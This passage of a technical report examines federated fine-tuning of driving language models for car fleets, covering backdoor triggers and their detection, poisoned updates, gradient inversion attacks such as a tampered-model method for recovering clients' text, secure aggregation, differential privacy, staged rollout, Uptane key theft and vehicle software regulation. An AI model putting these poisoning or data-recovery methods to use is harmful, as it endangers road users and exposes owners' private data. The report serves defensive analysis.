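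Language models sometimes repeat their training data, so another approach is to look for the trigger in the model's own output. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 texts that a poisoned model generated freely was related to its backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each answer back to the model as its next prompt. Only 2.16% of attempts produced a trigger, but with up to 200 attempts per model, the method found a trigger in five of the six models tested. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one of the six. A driving language model doesn't output images, so neither method could recover a yellow sticker, although they might recover a trigger phrase in a passenger's request.

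A server can also plant its own marker in the shared model and look for a backdoor's side effects on it. *Coward* (2025) describes an earlier method for image classifiers, in which the server trains the shared model to give chosen answers to images unrelated to its task. If a client then plants a backdoor that leads to one of the same answers, that client's training tends to preserve the marker, which lets the server identify the client. The marker also biases the shared model's answers to unfamiliar images, which makes the method a poor choice for cars. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, which a model that outputs sentences and paths doesn't have.

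Adding scenes after incidents is the most dependable of these replies, but it works only after a trigger has caused noticeable behaviour. If a car drives past a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the server can test every later update and the stored earlier ones on clips with that sticker. Like repair by safety training, this requires the operator to know which behaviour to look for. Someone must also link the incident to the sticker, which may take several incidents if the car's report mentions only a missed stop sign.

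Instead of weights, clients could send only their models' answers to a shared set of public prompts, as in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026). The server combines these answers into new training examples that every client trains on. A backdoor that the public prompts don't trigger would leave little trace in the answers, so it would probably not spread to other clients. A malicious client could still send false answers, but the server could read them and compare them with other clients' answers. For cars, the public prompts would be driving clips, and the fleet could learn about the overturned trailer in fog only if the clips included something like it.

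## Can updates stay private and still be checked?

Filters and behaviour tests need each car's individual update, but anyone who sees an update may be able to work out what the car recorded. Designers therefore hide the updates so that the server can compute only their sum, but this also hides poisoned updates. According to *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the two goals conflict because almost all methods that protect privacy support only linear operations, such as addition, while robust aggregation rules often have to compare updates and discard some. Most of the evidence below comes from small language models and general federated learning, though one system trains a language model for drones.

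### What an update gives away

During training, a computer works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, which is called the gradient. For many of a model's matrices, the gradient is a sum of the layer's inputs, each multiplied by some factor. If there are only a few inputs, someone who has the gradient can often recover them, which researchers call gradient inversion.

A server can recover training data from updates even if it follows the protocol. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FedSpy-LLM*, reconstructed clinical notes from the gradients that clients sent while training GPT-2. The reconstructed notes scored 77 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals when each gradient covered 16 text sequences, and 20 when it covered 128. They report that the attack also works when clients train only LoRA adapters. A car that trains on hundreds of clips before sending one update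 would mix its data further, which should make recovery harder.

LoRA looked like a partial protection because it gives an attacker few gradient values. An earlier attack, DAGER, could recover text from LoRA gradients only if the batch had no more tokens than the adapter's rank. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) removes this limit by assuming a malicious server that sends out a tampered model. The model passes each token's embedding through its layers almost unchanged and marks each position with numbers so large that each column of the B matrix responds to a single position. The victim's gradient for that column is then roughly a constant times the sum of the token's embedding and the position mark. The server divides by the constant, subtracts the mark and looks up the token that matches the result.

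The server can recover at most r tokens from each layer, where r is the adapter's rank. With rank 4 and four layers, Sami and colleagues recovered texts of 16 tokens almost perfectly from three of four small models. When the victim trained on 64 texts at once, the server still recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens. The attack also recovered small photographs that looked close to the originals. By the same count, the server could recover about 500 tokens per round from a driving model with 32 layers and rank-16 adapters. That is about half of a 1,000-token clip, although nobody has tried the attack on a model of that size. Batching images would probably protect them better than batching protects text, because the attack separates mixed words by comparing them with a fixed vocabulary.

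The tampered model is useless for its real task. Sami and colleagues argue that phone users wouldn't notice, since training runs in the background at night. A car could detect the problem by running the model on a few of its own clips before training, and stop if the planned paths are absurd.

Other recent work suggests that the risk is easy to underestimate. *SOMP* (2026) improves recovery most for long texts and large batches, where older attacks do worst. *TIGER* (2026) warns that older attacks' failure on noisy or compressed gradients is weak evidence that better attacks would also fail. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) makes a similar argument about practical training conditions.

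### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. Suppose cars A, B and C want to change a weight by 2, 5 and −1. Each pair of cars agrees on a secret number, called a mask. One car adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share −3.

| Car | True value | Masks | Value sent |
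|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 7 + 4 | 13 |
| B | 5 | − 7 + (−3) | −5 |
| C | −1 | − 4 − (−3) | −2 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server receives 13, −5 and −2, which add up to the true total of 6. In a real system, the masks are random numbers from a range so wide that a masked value reveals nothing. Two cars can agree on a mask even if all their messages pass through the server. Each car publishes a public key and combines its own private key with the other car's public key. Both arrive at the same secret, which the server can't compute, and use it to generate a mask for every weight.

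If car C loses its connection before sending, the server has 13 − 5 = 8, but the true total for A and B is 7. The extra 1 is left over from the masks they shared with C. With realistic masks, the leftover would be a very large random number, and the total would be unusable. To prevent this, each car splits its key into shares at the start of the round and gives one to each of the other cars. If a car disappears, the server collects its shares from enough of the remaining cars to rebuild the missing masks and subtract them.

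This exposes C's value if C was only slow. The server now has C's masks, which add up to −1, so when C's −2 arrives late, the server can calculate that the true value was −1. In the standard protocol, each car therefore also adds a private mask. For each car, the others help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

The standard protocol can recover when up to a third of the clients drop out, but a group of moving cars could easily lose more. It also doesn't suit late updates, because the masks in an update that is six versions late cancel only against updates from a round that has already closed. *OPA* (2024) proposes a scheme in which each client interacts only once, which would suit cars with poor reception. *Enabling Privacy-preserving and Drop-out Resilient Federated LLM Fine-tuning* (Bao, Cheng and colleagues) addresses dropouts in swarms of drones.

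A server can still learn a single car's update from a sum. If nine of the ten cars in a round are fakes that the server controls, it can subtract their known values to get the tenth car's update. Sami and colleagues also tested their attack on the sum of the gradients from 25 to 100 users. It recovered every token of the targeted 16-token texts and 80% of the tokens in the targeted 32-token texts. These rates didn't change with the number of users, which suggests that the server had made the other users' contributions to the relevant gradient values close to zero.

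### Limiting what the model remembers

Secure aggregation does nothing about what the finished model reveals, as in the attack that made a shared model give up other clients' secrets. Differential privacy limits this leak. Let D and D′ be two versions of the training data that differ only in one participant's contribution. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

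P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

At ε = 1, one participant can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times. The number δ, often one in 100,000, allows for rare exceptions to these limits.

The "participant" can be a whole car or a single clip. A car may record its owner's street in hundreds of clips, so a guarantee that covers one clip does little to protect the address. The exponent in the guarantee grows from ε for one clip to kε for k clips.

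To meet the definition for whole cars, the server shortens any update longer than a limit C, as in norm clipping, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum before dividing by the number of cars, n:

Δ = (1/n) (Σ clip(Δ_i, C) + N(0, σ²C²))

N(0, σ²C²) stands for a separate random number for each weight, with a standard deviation of σC. More noise makes ε smaller. With 100 cars and both σ and C set to 1, the noise on each weight is only about 0.01. But the 34-megabyte adapter from the earlier example has nearly 17 million weights, so the total noise has a length of about 41, while the average update has a length of at most 1. With 10,000 cars, the noise would have a length of 0.41. Some of it also cancels out over many rounds, but a fleet still needs many cars in each round to get this kind of privacy without too much noise.

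If the cars don't trust the server to add the noise, each can add a small share to its update before masking it, so that the shares add up to the required amount. Without secure aggregation, each car would have to add the full amount, because the server would see each update individually.

### Noise in both LoRA matrices

If both matrices of a LoRA adapter carry noise, N_B and N_A, their product becomes

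(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + N_B A + B N_A + N_B N_A

The last term is noise multiplied by noise. If each matrix were a single number, with B = 2, A = 3, and noise of 0.5 added to B and −0.4 added to A, the product would be 2.5 × 2.6 = 6.5 instead of 6. The last term hardly matters when the noise is small, but doubling the noise quadruples the term. Once the noise is larger than the numbers in the matrices, this term dominates.

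In 2024, Sun, Li and colleagues proposed FFA-LoRA, which freezes one of the two matrices. If every car keeps the same A and trains only B, adding noise N_B gives (B + N_B)A = BA + N_B A, so the noise is never multiplied by itself. Ahmed, Anisi and colleagues cite this result in their 2026 paper on the drone system, *Privacy Preserving Federated Fine Tuning of Large Language Models*, but train both matrices.

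Fixing A also suits secure aggregation, which reveals only sums to the server. The server can't compute the average of the products BA from the sum of the Bs and the sum of the As, so it can't avoid the mismatch that gradient assembly poisoning exploits. If all clients share one fixed A, the server needs only the sum of the Bs.

### Do clipping and noise stop a backdoor?

In principle, differential privacy for whole cars also limits poisoning, because its guarantee covers every possible training result, including a model with a backdoor. Suppose the chance of a dangerous behaviour is one in a million without a malicious car. Leaving δ aside, one malicious car could raise it to at most 2.7 in a million at ε = 1, and to 0.3% at ε = 8. With k malicious cars, the chance can grow by a factor of up to e^(kε), so at ε = 8 the limit for two cars is above 100% and therefore meaningless.

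The experimental evidence is less encouraging. In the image benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, norm clipping alone did not reduce the errors attackers had chosen. FLAME, which also adds noise, did reduce them, but its grouping of updates may explain most of that reduction.

The guarantee also requires every update to stay within the limit C. If each car clips its own update and then masks it, a malicious car can skip the clipping, and the server can't detect this.

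### Checking updates that stay hidden

Four approaches try to give the server some control over updates it can't read. They differ most in how much they can check.

| Approach | What it can check | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bound proofs | The size of an update | Pass or fail, and the sum |
| Filtering encrypted updates | Distances or angles between updates | Depends on who holds the decryption key |
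| Small groups | Each group's sum | Each group's sum |
| Trusted hardware | Anything, including how the model behaves | The filtered average, if the hardware holds |

**Bound proofs.** *RoFL* (2021) has each client send a commitment to every number in its update. The commitment hides the number from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can add up the commitments and check that they match the sum it receives. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that every number, or the length of the whole update, is within a limit.

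The server took 19 to 20 seconds per client to check an update of 262,000 parameters. The adapter in the earlier example is 64 times as large. If the time grows in proportion, one such server would take about 21 minutes to check one car's update and about 35 hours to check updates from 100 cars, although the work is easy to divide among many machines.

When the limit applies to each number separately, the server can check a random sample instead of every number. *RoFL* assumes that a harmful update must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of its numbers and accepts a one-in-100-million chance of missing it. About 3,700 checks are then enough, however large the model is. But if an attacker put one huge number among 17 million, a sample of 3,700 would have only a 0.02% chance of including it.

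Later designs use similar proofs. *Armadillo* (2025) proves limits on an update's largest number and its overall length, using a single server. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients first scale their updates to a standard length, so none can gain influence by sending a longer one. The paper also suggests group signatures that reveal when one member submits twice. In a fleet, these could stop a car from submitting updates under several pseudonyms without revealing which car it is.

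*PRECAD* (2021) avoids such proofs by using two servers. A client splits each number in its update into two random parts, for example 5 into 12 and −7, and sends one part to each server. The servers together check whether the update obeys the clipping limit and learn only the answer. This catches updates that clients failed to clip, but the updates stay private only if the two servers do not share what they receive. A carmaker could run one server and an outside auditor the other.

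All these methods limit the size of an update, so they stop model replacement. But the malicious value of 0.8 among honest values near 1 would pass all of them. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems keep to simple statements like these because clients have to do the extra computing.

**Filtering encrypted updates.** Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. Adding encrypted numbers takes little computation, but comparing or multiplying them takes far more. Krum needs both, including about 83 billion multiplications for 100 cars with the example adapter.

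*Lancelot* (2024) aims to make robust filtering efficient under this kind of encryption. It describes earlier systems that compare the directions of encrypted updates or combine encryption with zero-knowledge proofs. Someone has to hold the key that decrypts the result, and if the server holds it, the server can read the updates.

Two systems reduce the overhead of encryption for language models, but they are designed for privacy, not for checking updates. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) switches off the less important LoRA parameters and encrypts the updates. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) encrypts only the parameters it ranks as most important. A server could run an ordinary filter on the parameters that *SHE-LoRA* leaves unencrypted, but an attacker who knew which parameters were encrypted would poison those instead.

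**Small groups.** The server can also apply secure aggregation within groups of, say, ten cars and then compare the groups' sums. Splitting 100 cars into ten groups reduces the number of shared masks from 4,950 to 450, but a single malicious car can spoil its group's sum. If 10% of cars are malicious, only about 35% of groups of ten have no malicious car, so a rule that needs most groups to be free of malicious cars would usually fail. With groups of two, 81% would have no malicious car, but each car's update would be hidden only by being added to one other. If 0.1% of cars are malicious, 99% of groups of ten have none, and the method looks reasonable.

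**Trusted hardware at the server.** Cars can encrypt their updates for a protected area inside the server's processor. The program there decrypts them, runs any filter or behaviour test the maker chooses and releases only the filtered average. Before sending anything, each car uses remote attestation to check which program the server is running. The adapters from 100 cars take up 3.4 gigabytes and Alpamayo 1.5 takes up another 22 gigabytes, so both would fit in the protected memory of one H100.

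Judging by ExclaveFL, the slowdown is also modest, at less than 12%. This is probably the most practical approach for a carmaker, because it is the only one of the four that permits tests on driving clips. However, protected memory can leak secrets, and the hardware is meant to hide the updates from an operator who usually has physical access to it. The protected program should also prepare the model that goes out to the cars. Otherwise, a malicious server could still send them a tampered one, as in the attack by Sami and colleagues.

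### A drone system that combines the defences

The system by Ahmed and colleagues, led from the University of Essex, is the closest to a complete design for vehicles with a language model. It turns an operator's sentence, such as a request to fly to a bridge and take thermal photos, into a JSON command that a flight controller can execute. It uses TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, with rank-16 LoRA adapters that have about 4.5 million parameters, or 18 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

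The team simulated five drones on one GPU for 20 rounds. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, wrote the 14,446 pairs of instructions and commands, which cover navigation, surveillance, inspection, emergencies, formation flying and status reports. The team divided the roughly 12,000 training pairs unevenly, so that some drones saw mostly one or two kinds of mission. Training progressed more slowly with the most uneven split, but after 20 rounds the commands were as good as with an almost even split.

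Each drone clips its gradients, adds noise after every training step and masks its update. The server then combines the updates with Krum or the trimmed mean. In the attack below, malicious drones reverse and double their updates. BLEU measures how closely the output matches the reference text. The last two columns count only valid commands. All rows except the first use differential privacy with a stated ε of 8.

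| Method | Malicious drones | BLEU | Valid JSON | Right type | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | 0 | 0.862 | 100% | 99.4% | 88.4% |
| Plain averaging | 0 | 0.870 | 100% | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Krum | 1 | 0.861 | 100% | 97.8% | 86.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 0.854 | 100% | 95.6% | 86.8% |
| Krum | 2 | 0.821 | 100% | 87.8% | 77.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 0.802 | 99.2% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
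| Plain averaging | 2 | 0.620 | 76.6% | 51.7% | 50.7% |

With one malicious drone, Krum kept the model close to central training. With two, every command was still valid JSON, but about one in eight was the wrong type, such as a navigation command in an emergency. The paper's discussion attributes the fall to 76.6% valid commands to a single malicious drone, but its results show that figure only with two. In a separate test without privacy noise, plain averaging still worked fairly well with one such attacker (BLEU score 0.843). When one drone sent large random numbers instead, the model produced no valid commands.

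Ahmed and colleagues also report that privacy had almost no effect on BLEU, which stayed between 0.863 and 0.867 as ε varied from 1 to 16. For five drones, masking took 2.9 seconds per round.

### Do the layers really work together?

The main difficulty is that the published algorithm runs Krum or the trimmed mean on masked updates, but the masks cancel only when the updates are added together. In the three-car example, the true values 2, 5 and −1 have a median of 2, while the masked values 13, −5 and −2 have a meaningless median of −2. With real masks, Krum would measure distances between random numbers and then choose an update that is still masked. A model trained that way couldn't produce 100% valid commands, so the filters in the experiments must have run on unmasked updates. The results therefore show that filtering works alongside a little noise, but not that it works on updates the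 server can't see.

The privacy figures also need checking, because the real ε is probably much higher than the stated one. Differential privacy normally adds noise to the clipped gradient before the optimiser turns it into weight changes. The drones instead add noise to the weights afterwards, in an amount that would suit the simplest optimiser. But they use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step so that clipping no longer limits how far the weights move. In the tests of different ε values, AdamW could move a weight by roughly 0.0002 in one step, while the noise at ε = 8 was about 0.0000016. Such relatively small noise would also help explain why it did no visible harm.

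Even if the accounting were right, the guarantee would cover one command rather than everything a drone has recorded, because the clipping applies to single examples. Ahmed and colleagues first tried adding noise once per round to a drone's whole update. At ε = 8, the noise was more than 4,700 times as large as the signal, and the model collapsed by the second round.

The result for two malicious drones is also fragile. Krum can tolerate only one malicious drone among five. With two, it scores each update by its distance to a single neighbour, so if both malicious drones sent the same update, that distance would be zero and Krum would choose their update every time. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the rule. They also ran each full configuration only once.

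### Would the numbers hold for cars?

Masking would probably be fast enough for a parked car. Ahmed and colleagues warn that their method becomes a bottleneck beyond 15 to 20 drones, because the total time grows with the number of pairs and reaches 56 seconds per round for 20 drones. But that total, about 0.3 seconds per pair, appears to add up the work of all the drones, which real vehicles would do at the same time. Each car in a round of 100 would need 99 masks, and the example adapter has nearly four times as many parameters as the drones' adapter, so masking would take a car just under two minutes on a similar processor. Lost connections are the bigger obstacle, and the paper describes no way to recover from them.

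The small penalty for privacy probably would not carry over to cars, because an owner needs protection for all of the car's data. If the ratio of 4,700 to 1 applied to cars and each added its own full noise, about 22 million cars would have to take part in each round to reduce the noise in the average to the size of the signal. If secure aggregation let the cars share the noise, about 4,700 would be enough. Drawing cars at random from a much larger fleet would further reduce the number needed.

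The filtering results are the least likely to transfer from drones to cars. One language model wrote all the drones' data in one fixed format, so their honest updates differ far less than those from cars driving in snow and desert. A controller can also reject a wrong field in a command more easily than a path that bends half a metre too close to a cyclist.

Much of this is simpler when the clients are manufacturers. Six companies need only 15 shared masks, their servers rarely drop out, and they can afford hardware like ExclaveFL's. But with only six participants, differential privacy would need far too much noise to hide a whole company's contribution, and Krum could tolerate only one malicious company.

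## How does a new model reach the cars safely?

Each training round leaves a new version of the model on the server, but the manufacturer doesn't have to install that version in the cars. It can first run tests that would take too long to repeat every round, and it can configure the cars to reject weights from anyone else. In many countries, approval rules also affect how often the model that drives a car can change.

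### Training on one version, driving with another

A car that trains every night needs recent weights to start from, but it can drive for months on the same weights. The server can therefore send a training release, which the car uses only for training, and a separate driving release, which it uses to plan its path. If both use the same base model, the car stores that model once and keeps two adapters, each 34 megabytes in the earlier example.

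A bad training release could expose the car's recordings, as in the attack by Sami and colleagues, even though it can't steer the car. The car should therefore check the release's signature before training.

A car could also drive with an adapter it has just trained itself. The car would adapt quickly to local roads, but every car would run different weights that nobody had tested.

### Freezing a version and recording its origin

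To prepare a driving release, engineers freeze one version of the model, compute its hash, and attach every later test result to that hash. If they change the file afterwards, the hash changes and the tests start again. They should freeze the exact file that the cars will run. Makers often compress a model to speed it up, and compression can change its answers, so tests on the uncompressed version don't fully cover the compressed one.

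The maker also needs a provenance record, which shows how the version came about. For a federated model, it should contain:

- the hash and supplier of the base model
- the starting version of each round, the clients that took part and the hash of each update
- the aggregation rule, and which updates the server rejected or shortened
- the test results and the version of the test scenes.

If the maker keeps the updates themselves, it can examine them again later. The adapters from 60 rounds of 100 cars total about 204 gigabytes, which costs little to store. But updates can reveal what the cars recorded, so the maker should encrypt this archive and delete it after a set time. With secure aggregation, the maker can record which cars took part but not what each one contributed.

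### Simulation and shadow mode

The maker can test one frozen version much more thoroughly than it can test every update. At the illustrative prices used earlier, simulating drives for every update in one round would cost the same as 100,000 drives with a single frozen version.

The next test, called shadow mode, takes place on real roads. The new model runs in ordinary cars and plans paths from live camera images, but it doesn't control the car. The car compares each planned path with what the driver or the current release does, and reports large differences. If 10,000 cars each did this for an hour a day over two weeks and reported one large difference per hour, engineers would receive 140,000 reports. They could cut that number by asking only for scenes in which the current release agreed with the driver and the new model didn't.

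Shadow mode can expose a backdoor without causing harm. If a car comes to a stop sign with a yellow sticker that triggers the backdoor, the driver stops, the shadow model plans to drive on, and the car reports the difference. However, an attacker can wait to put up the stickers until the model is in control.

Running the shadow model also takes extra computation for every decision, so a car might run it once a second instead of four times. The second adapter needs little extra memory. The test is also open-loop, meaning that the shadow model's decisions don't affect how the car drives.

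### Why start with a few cars?

After signing the driving release, the maker can send it to a small group of cars, wait, and then widen the group, for example from 0.1% of the fleet to 1%, 10% and finally all of it. The size of the group determines which faults are likely to appear. If a fault affects one car in 1,000, a group of 100 cars has about a 10% chance of including an affected car. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 cars. The group should also cover every climate, country and set of sensors in the fleet.

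A faulty update can reach thousands of cars, as one from Jeep did in October 2025. Jeep sent an infotainment update to its 4xe plug-in hybrids on Friday 10 October, according to the Cars.com article *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. Over the weekend, owners reported that their cars had suddenly lost power while driving.

Jeep's manufacturer, FCA US, described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. After the update, the unit that connects the car to the mobile network sometimes failed to communicate fully with the processor that controls the hybrid system. The processor could then reset while the car was moving, cutting the car's power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 Wranglers, and FCA US estimated that all of them had the defect. It knew of no accidents or injuries.

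FCA US opened its investigation on 14 October, four days after the release. On the same day, NHTSA called to say it had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US prevented further power losses by changing its server settings, but it was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report on 17 October.

The recall report doesn't show whether the company had released the update in stages. A first stage of 1% would have exposed about 242 of these cars instead of 24,238. But the company would have needed more than complaints to spot the fault at that stage. By 15 October, FCA US had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the problem, or about one for every 100 recalled cars. At that rate, 242 cars would have produced two or three records, which a busy support desk could easily overlook. An automatic count of processor resets would have given a much clearer signal.

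For a driving model, the maker could count hard braking, driver takeovers and paths that the separate planner rejected. It should keep some cars on the old release for comparison, because snow also makes takeovers more frequent. A maker that watched only the driving model might miss a fault like Jeep's, where an update to the communications unit cut power to the wheels.

### How Uptane protects the delivery

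A staged release is of little use if attackers can send their own weights to the cars. Uptane is an open framework for securing software updates to road vehicles. Its standard, now at version 2.1.0, aims to limit the damage when attackers break into part of the update system. The standard calls each file that a car installs an image, and a LoRA adapter could be one.

The maker runs two servers, called repositories. The image repository holds all the images, with signed descriptions of each. People control it and change it fairly rarely. The director repository is automated and decides which images each car should install, using a database of every vehicle and the software on its computers.

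Each repository divides signing among four roles. The table gives the number of keys that Uptane's deployment guide suggests, where "5 of 8" means that any five of eight keys must sign. The repository can't reach an offline key, such as one on a USB stick in a safe. A server can use an online key automatically.

| Role | What it signs | Image repository | Director repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | 5 of 8, offline | 5 of 8, offline |
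| Targets | The name, size and hash of each image | 3 of 4, offline | 1, online |
| Snapshot | The current version of every Targets file | 1 of 2, usually online | 1, online |
| Timestamp | Whether anything has changed | 1 of 2, usually online | 1, online |

An update then goes through these steps:

1. The car's primary computer sends the director a signed list of the software on each computer in the car.
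2. The director compares the list with its database and signs instructions for that car.
3. The primary checks the signatures, version numbers and expiry dates of the files from both repositories. It also checks that both give the same size and hash for the image.
4. The primary downloads the image, checks its hash and passes it to the secondary computer that will run it.
5. The secondary makes its own checks before it installs the image.

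The comparison in step 3 is the core of what Uptane calls full verification. Every primary must do full verification, and secondaries should if they can. A weak secondary, such as a small controller, may instead do partial verification, which covers only the director's Targets file and the current time. A computer that can run a driving language model can easily do full verification.

The expiry dates protect against a freeze attack, in which someone keeps sending a car old files with valid signatures to hide a newer release. An attacker might do this to keep a fleet on a model with a backdoor after the maker has released a fix. The guide suggests that the director's Targets, Snapshot and Timestamp files expire after about a day and its Root file after about a year. A car rejects an expired file and reports a possible attack.

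### What can an attacker do with a stolen key?

Uptane spreads the keys so that one theft is not enough to install malicious weights on a computer that does full verification.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What still protects the cars |
|---|---|---|
| One car's own key | Send false reports about that car's software | The key can't sign releases |
| One of the eight Root keys | Nothing alone | Four more signatures are necessary |
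| Image repository's Timestamp key | Hide a new release, if the thief also controls the car's connection | The key can't approve an image |
| Director's online keys | Withhold releases or order genuine images that don't work together | The image must also match the image repository |
| A supplier's signing key | Sign malicious images for that supplier's parts | The thief must also get into both repositories |

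The director's keys are the most exposed because they are online. An attacker who had them could tell a car to install an adapter with the wrong version of the base model. An adapter trained for version 3 usually has the same matrix sizes as one for version 4, so the car could load the mismatched pair without an error message and then drive badly. Both files would be genuine and have valid signatures. The maker could prevent this by including the base model's hash in the adapter's signed description and having the car check it.

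A secondary that does only partial verification is more vulnerable, because it relies on the director's signature and never checks the image repository. An attacker who had the director's Targets key and controlled the car's primary could install anything on that secondary.

Uptane assumes that attackers won't control both repositories at once. That may be optimistic if the same staff accounts give access to both. An intruder who got as far into a carmaker's systems as Kaspersky's auditors did might reach both repositories.

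Recovering from a key theft is slow. The holders of the Root keys revoke the stolen keys and issue new ones, which a car with full verification can receive wirelessly. Uptane's guide still recommends a manual update, for example at a dealership, because without trusted hardware the maker can't be sure that a compromised computer has accepted the new software. If the maker's image repository keys were stolen, it might have to recall every car for this update.

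### What a signature doesn't prove

If poisoned updates have planted the yellow-sticker backdoor and the maker's tests miss it, every signature and hash on the release will still be correct, because these checks show only who released the weights and that nobody has altered them since.

Uptane does not cover this problem, other malware inside a trusted package, or attacks on the systems that build the software. In federated training, the cars that send updates are part of the build system, and most of them belong to strangers. An attacker can poison the training without any of the keys in the table above.

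Uptane recommends combining its framework with tools that protect the software build process, such as in-toto, which keeps a signed record of each step. For a federated model, these records would work much like ExclaveFL's, and they couldn't show that the cars' recordings were genuine either.

The people who hold the Targets keys can provide a further check if each refuses to sign until they have seen the provenance record and the test results. One might come from the training team, one from safety testing and one from security. Such a review is practical for a driving release every few weeks. If the maker released a driving model after every nightly round, it would soon be tempted to put the Targets keys online and let a server sign. The maker could sign training releases with a separate online key that the cars' driving software would not accept.

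### Which rules apply?

The EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Within this process, UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains both in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, last revised in May 2026. Under both regulations, authorities audit the maker's management systems as well as approving the vehicle.

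Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to show that it manages risks from its suppliers. On a reasonable reading, these suppliers would include those that provide a base model or an outside model that labels the cars' clips. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024.

The EU brought Regulation 156 into its rules in stages. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) amended the technical requirements for type approval to cover software updates. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the rules have applied since 7 July 2026 to all new complete vehicles in large series whose makers send updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. For vehicles that one company finishes on another's chassis, the deadline is July 2029.

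UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the official EU publication of the regulation in Spanish, requires the maker to be able to identify every software version, work out which vehicles an update suits, protect the update from tampering and record that it passed its tests. The certificate for the maker's update process lasts at most three years. The required records describe the software before and after each update but need not include who helped to train it, so a maker that kept only these would have no provenance record for a federated model.

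The English text from the UN (2021) also requires that a car can restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted. A poisoned model that installs correctly would not trigger this requirement.

Two technical standards support these rules. ISO 24089, on software update engineering, is the closest match to Regulation 156. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, from training data to monitoring after release. It is more relevant to poisoning because it covers training, but it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

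China has its own mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to existing types from January 2028. Carmakers there must also file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before releasing them, which would be a burden for a fleet that changed its driving model every night.

The United States has no type approval, so makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and can generally send out new weights without prior permission. If a maker finds that an update has created a safety defect, it has to tell NHTSA within five working days and fix the cars. In the Jeep case, FCA US decided on 16 October that there was a defect and reported it the next day. This system acts after the harm has begun, so American drivers depend more on the maker's own staged release.

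The EU AI Act largely leaves vehicles to the type-approval rules. Most of its duties don't apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include the vehicle type-approval regulation. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including resilience to data poisoning, into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The requirements would bind carmakers through those future rules.

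### Does a change of weights need a new approval?

A change of weights doesn't automatically need further approval. The UN text defines software as the part of an electronic control system that "consists of digital data and instruction", which seems to include weights. A new driving release is therefore a software update, and the maker has to assess and record its effects, mainly whether it affects an approved system, whether it adds or alters a function, and whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle.

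If a change affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents, the maker must notify the approval authority. The authority can either accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for a new test report. UN Regulation 156 sets out this procedure for the approvals it covers, and other UN Regulations have similar clauses for their own systems.

Updating a model that only explains dashboard warning lights probably wouldn't affect any approved system. An update is harder to assess if the model plans the path for automated lane keeping, because engineers can't tell from a change in millions of weights that braking is unaffected. They would probably have to repeat the approval tests to show that the old results still hold. The dual-system design could make this easier if the separate planner enforced the approved limits and only the language model advising it changed.

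The rules for identifying a car's software are still developing. A car can carry an identification number, called an RXSWIN, for the software relevant to a particular approval, and the maker must change it when an update leads to an extended or new approval. An amended version of Regulation 156, adopted at a UN meeting in November 2025, revises the rules for these numbers, according to *UN R156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Under a later clarification on the site, updates to registered cars need a number for each approval the maker assesses, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system.

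Regulators have not settled how to number approvals as the software changes. An action plan from February 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA*, proposes a numbering system for approval extensions that accounts for software updates. In September 2026, UN experts were still discussing how to add provisions on software updates to the other vehicle regulations.

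Nightly training can continue under these rules if the cars don't drive with the result. UN rules define executing an update as installing and activating it. A training release that never controls the car arguably doesn't alter an approved system, although the maker would have to show that training can't interfere with driving. The regulation has no separate category for training in the car, so an approval authority would have to decide. A car that drove with its own newly trained adapter would be much harder to approve, because the maker must be able to identify the software in its cars, and no one would have registered or tested that version.

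Suppose testing, shadow mode and the authority's review take eight weeks together. With one round a night, each driving release would combine 56 more rounds than the last, and the fleet would get six or seven releases a year. A lesson one car learned from an overturned trailer in fog would reach the others about two months late, or later if it just missed a release. The delay also helps security, because if someone discovers in the fifth week that attackers had hijacked a vehicle line, the maker can discard the frozen version and retrain without those cars before the model has driven anyone.

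## What can be done once a poisoned update is in use?

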